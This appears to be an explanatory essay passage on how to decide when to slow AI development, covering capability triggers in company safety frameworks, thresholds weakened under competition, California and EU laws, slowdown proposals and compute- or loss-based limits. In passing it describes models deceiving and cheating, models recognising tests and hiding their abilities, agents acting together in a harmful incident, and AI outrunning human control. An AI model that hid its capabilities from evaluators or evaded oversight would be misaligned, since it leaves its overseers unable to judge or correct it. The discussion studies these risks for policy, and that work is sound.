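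One weakness of the comparison is that human progress was slow. Humans had brains of roughly the modern size for more than 200,000 years before anyone reached the Moon, and most of the progress came from accumulated knowledge. Such a slow process leaves time for warnings. AI could go through the same process much faster, but a large jump in ability could still be visible.

The argument is also little help in deciding when to stop, because nobody knew in 2015 or 2023 either at what point AI would become too dangerous. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time to learn from them.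 This is a good reason to slow down later rather than sooner, provided the slowdown still comes before AI becomes too dangerous.

How much Yudkowsky and Soares's worry should count depends on how likely a clear warning is to come before a disaster, and how likely governments are then to react in time. Suppose governments plan to halt AI development as soon as there is such a warning. Suppose also that, if a disaster is coming, there is a 70% chance of a warning first, and then a 50% chance that governments react in time. The plan would work in only 35% of cases. Better monitoring could raise the first probability, but not the second.

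In 2026, an incident with OpenAI's agents provided a warning of at least one danger without doing great harm, though this doesn't show that the next danger will also come with a warning. The incident helped persuade industry leaders to call for a slowdown. But the White House responded with a voluntary agreement, which suggests that the harder part may be getting governments to act.

If a disaster could mean extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares can justify a halt without being confident that the disaster will happen. With damage a thousand times that in the earlier table, a halt that prevented 90% of it would be worthwhile if the probability of disaster were about one in 3,000. The main dispute is then over what people would lose during a halt and whether it could prevent that much damage, since rivals might continue in secret.

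### Triggers set in advance

People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A developer or regulator can name a dangerous capability in advance, choose a test for it and specify the safeguards required if the test shows that a model has it. Nobody has to pay for the safeguards until there is evidence, which should appeal to people who prefer to wait. But evidence of the capability is enough, so the safeguards can start before anyone gets hurt.

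Several AI companies have adopted safety frameworks that work this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a developer can have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. Someone has to decide how large a difference matters. If 4 out of 40 novices succeed without the model and 6 out of 40 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

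Anthropic's framework is one example of a trigger for action. In early 2025, it required extra safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could significantly help novices with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need these safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues report that the company added them to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

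Anthropic thus acted on weaker evidence than the wording of its trigger required. It acted because it could not show that the model was safe enough, rather than waiting to show that it was dangerous. Strong versions of the precautionary principle use the same burden of proof, although here failing to meet it led to safeguards rather than a ban.

A trigger also has to go off early enough to leave time to prepare safeguards. Google sets an "early warning" level below the level it considers critical, and reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the warning level for cyberattacks. If a company needs six months to prepare its safeguards and the relevant ability doubles every two months, the warning level can be no higher than 12.5% of the critical level, where the test may detect very little.

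#### Unreliable tests

Triggers based on tests are less reliable when models can recognise that they are being tested. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. Of the 76 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 5%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and hide what they can do, the test catches only 8 of the 20. Then 84 models pass and 12 of them are dangerous, or about 14%. A regulator willing to accept a 10% chance that a passing model is dangerous could no longer rely on the test.

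METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied abilities that could speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these abilities were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A trigger for action that depends on measuring them may therefore become less reliable as it becomes more important.

Outsiders often can't check the results either. Anthropic gave METR unusually extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's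 judgement.

Triggers also cover only the dangers on the list. A company might test one copy of a model for knowledge of weapons and miss what hundreds of copies would do when acting together, as OpenAI's agents did.

#### Thresholds revised under pressure

Companies can change the triggers they set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good while others raced ahead.

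The first version of a threshold is partly guesswork, so a developer that learns more should be able to correct it. But the company itself decides whether a change is a correction or an excuse, and it does so under commercial pressure. Each company can also point to the others to justify weakening its safeguards, so safeguards could become weaker everywhere even if every company would prefer them to stay strong. These problems are the best argument for putting triggers into law.

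### Laws and proposals in late 2026

By early December 2026, the binding laws on advanced AI in California and the EU mostly served to gather evidence. Nearly all measures that would slow development were still proposals.

| Measure | Status | Type |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Evidence-gathering |
| EU duties for the most capable models | In force since August 2025 | Evidence-gathering, with some precaution |
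| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Wait-and-see, with some evidence-gathering |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Under way at Anthropic | Evidence-gathering |
| A coordinated slowdown | Proposed by industry leaders | Precaution |
| Lawsuit seeking a halt | Filed in November 2026 | Precaution |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Planned for 2027 | Mostly evidence-gathering |
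| Limits based on measured capability | Proposed by OpenAI, discussed by Anthropic | Precaution, with triggers set in advance |

#### California and the EU

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law closely follows the approach Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The law doesn't define which risks are too high, so a developer can comply by honestly describing a weak framework.

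The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, report serious incidents and reduce the risks they find. The duty to reduce risks is precautionary because it applies before anyone has suffered harm.

Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. California's threshold is 10^26 operations in training, while the EU presumes that a model above 10^25 is in its strictest category. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, arguing that a mistake means only some unnecessary paperwork. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen, so a dangerous model could eventually stay below the threshold. They advise lawmakers to be ready to replace computing power as the measure, as well as to change the threshold.

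#### The calls for a slowdown

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone in a country may develop AI above a specified capability level. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers train on the output of American models and could steal American companies' methods. That is plausible, but the American lead could still shrink.

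Amodei's essay followed in September. He was worried about the incident with OpenAI's agents, and also that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He believes even an extra year or two to work on safety would greatly reduce the danger, but he doesn't want to stop training models.

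*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. A few days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down. A slowdown could protect the leader's position. But Amodei also asked governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, which would make self-serving limits easier to detect.

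The White House chose self-regulation on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits may produce useful evidence, but the accord does not require the companies to slow down.

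In November, Amodei (2026) therefore turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader limits on the pace of progress. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he finds Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that the company encourages others to race by competing for the lead.

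#### The lawsuit and the Manchester Compact

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

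The groups are seeking the most precautionary measure, but through a court, where they will have to prove their case. The suit could also reduce the evidence about risks, because executives may stop giving candid warnings if these help opponents win in court. Casper and colleagues want to avoid this problem by making every developer document its risks.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Most of these measures would produce evidence. The demand that humans always keep control of AI is precautionary, but it will restrict little until governments agree on what counts as losing control. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before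 a British AI law, so the government is still waiting to legislate at home.

#### Measuring what to limit

Slowing AI development requires a measurable limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half of the computing power serves customers. They found that simple record-keeping could not verify such a limit, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that stricter audits could reduce the error to about 6%.

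Companies might also pass off capability research as safety work. If a company limited to 20% did this with another 10%, it would be spending 50% more on capability research than the rules allowed. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count doubtful work as capability research, even if some of it doesn't speed up progress, than miss work that does. The drawback is that some real safety research would count against a company's allowance.

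The alternative is to measure the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Researchers often convert it into *perplexity*. A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

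Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published his company's own figures. Loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, and limits based on it would not depend on guessing which dangerous skills to test for. But he warned that a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same.
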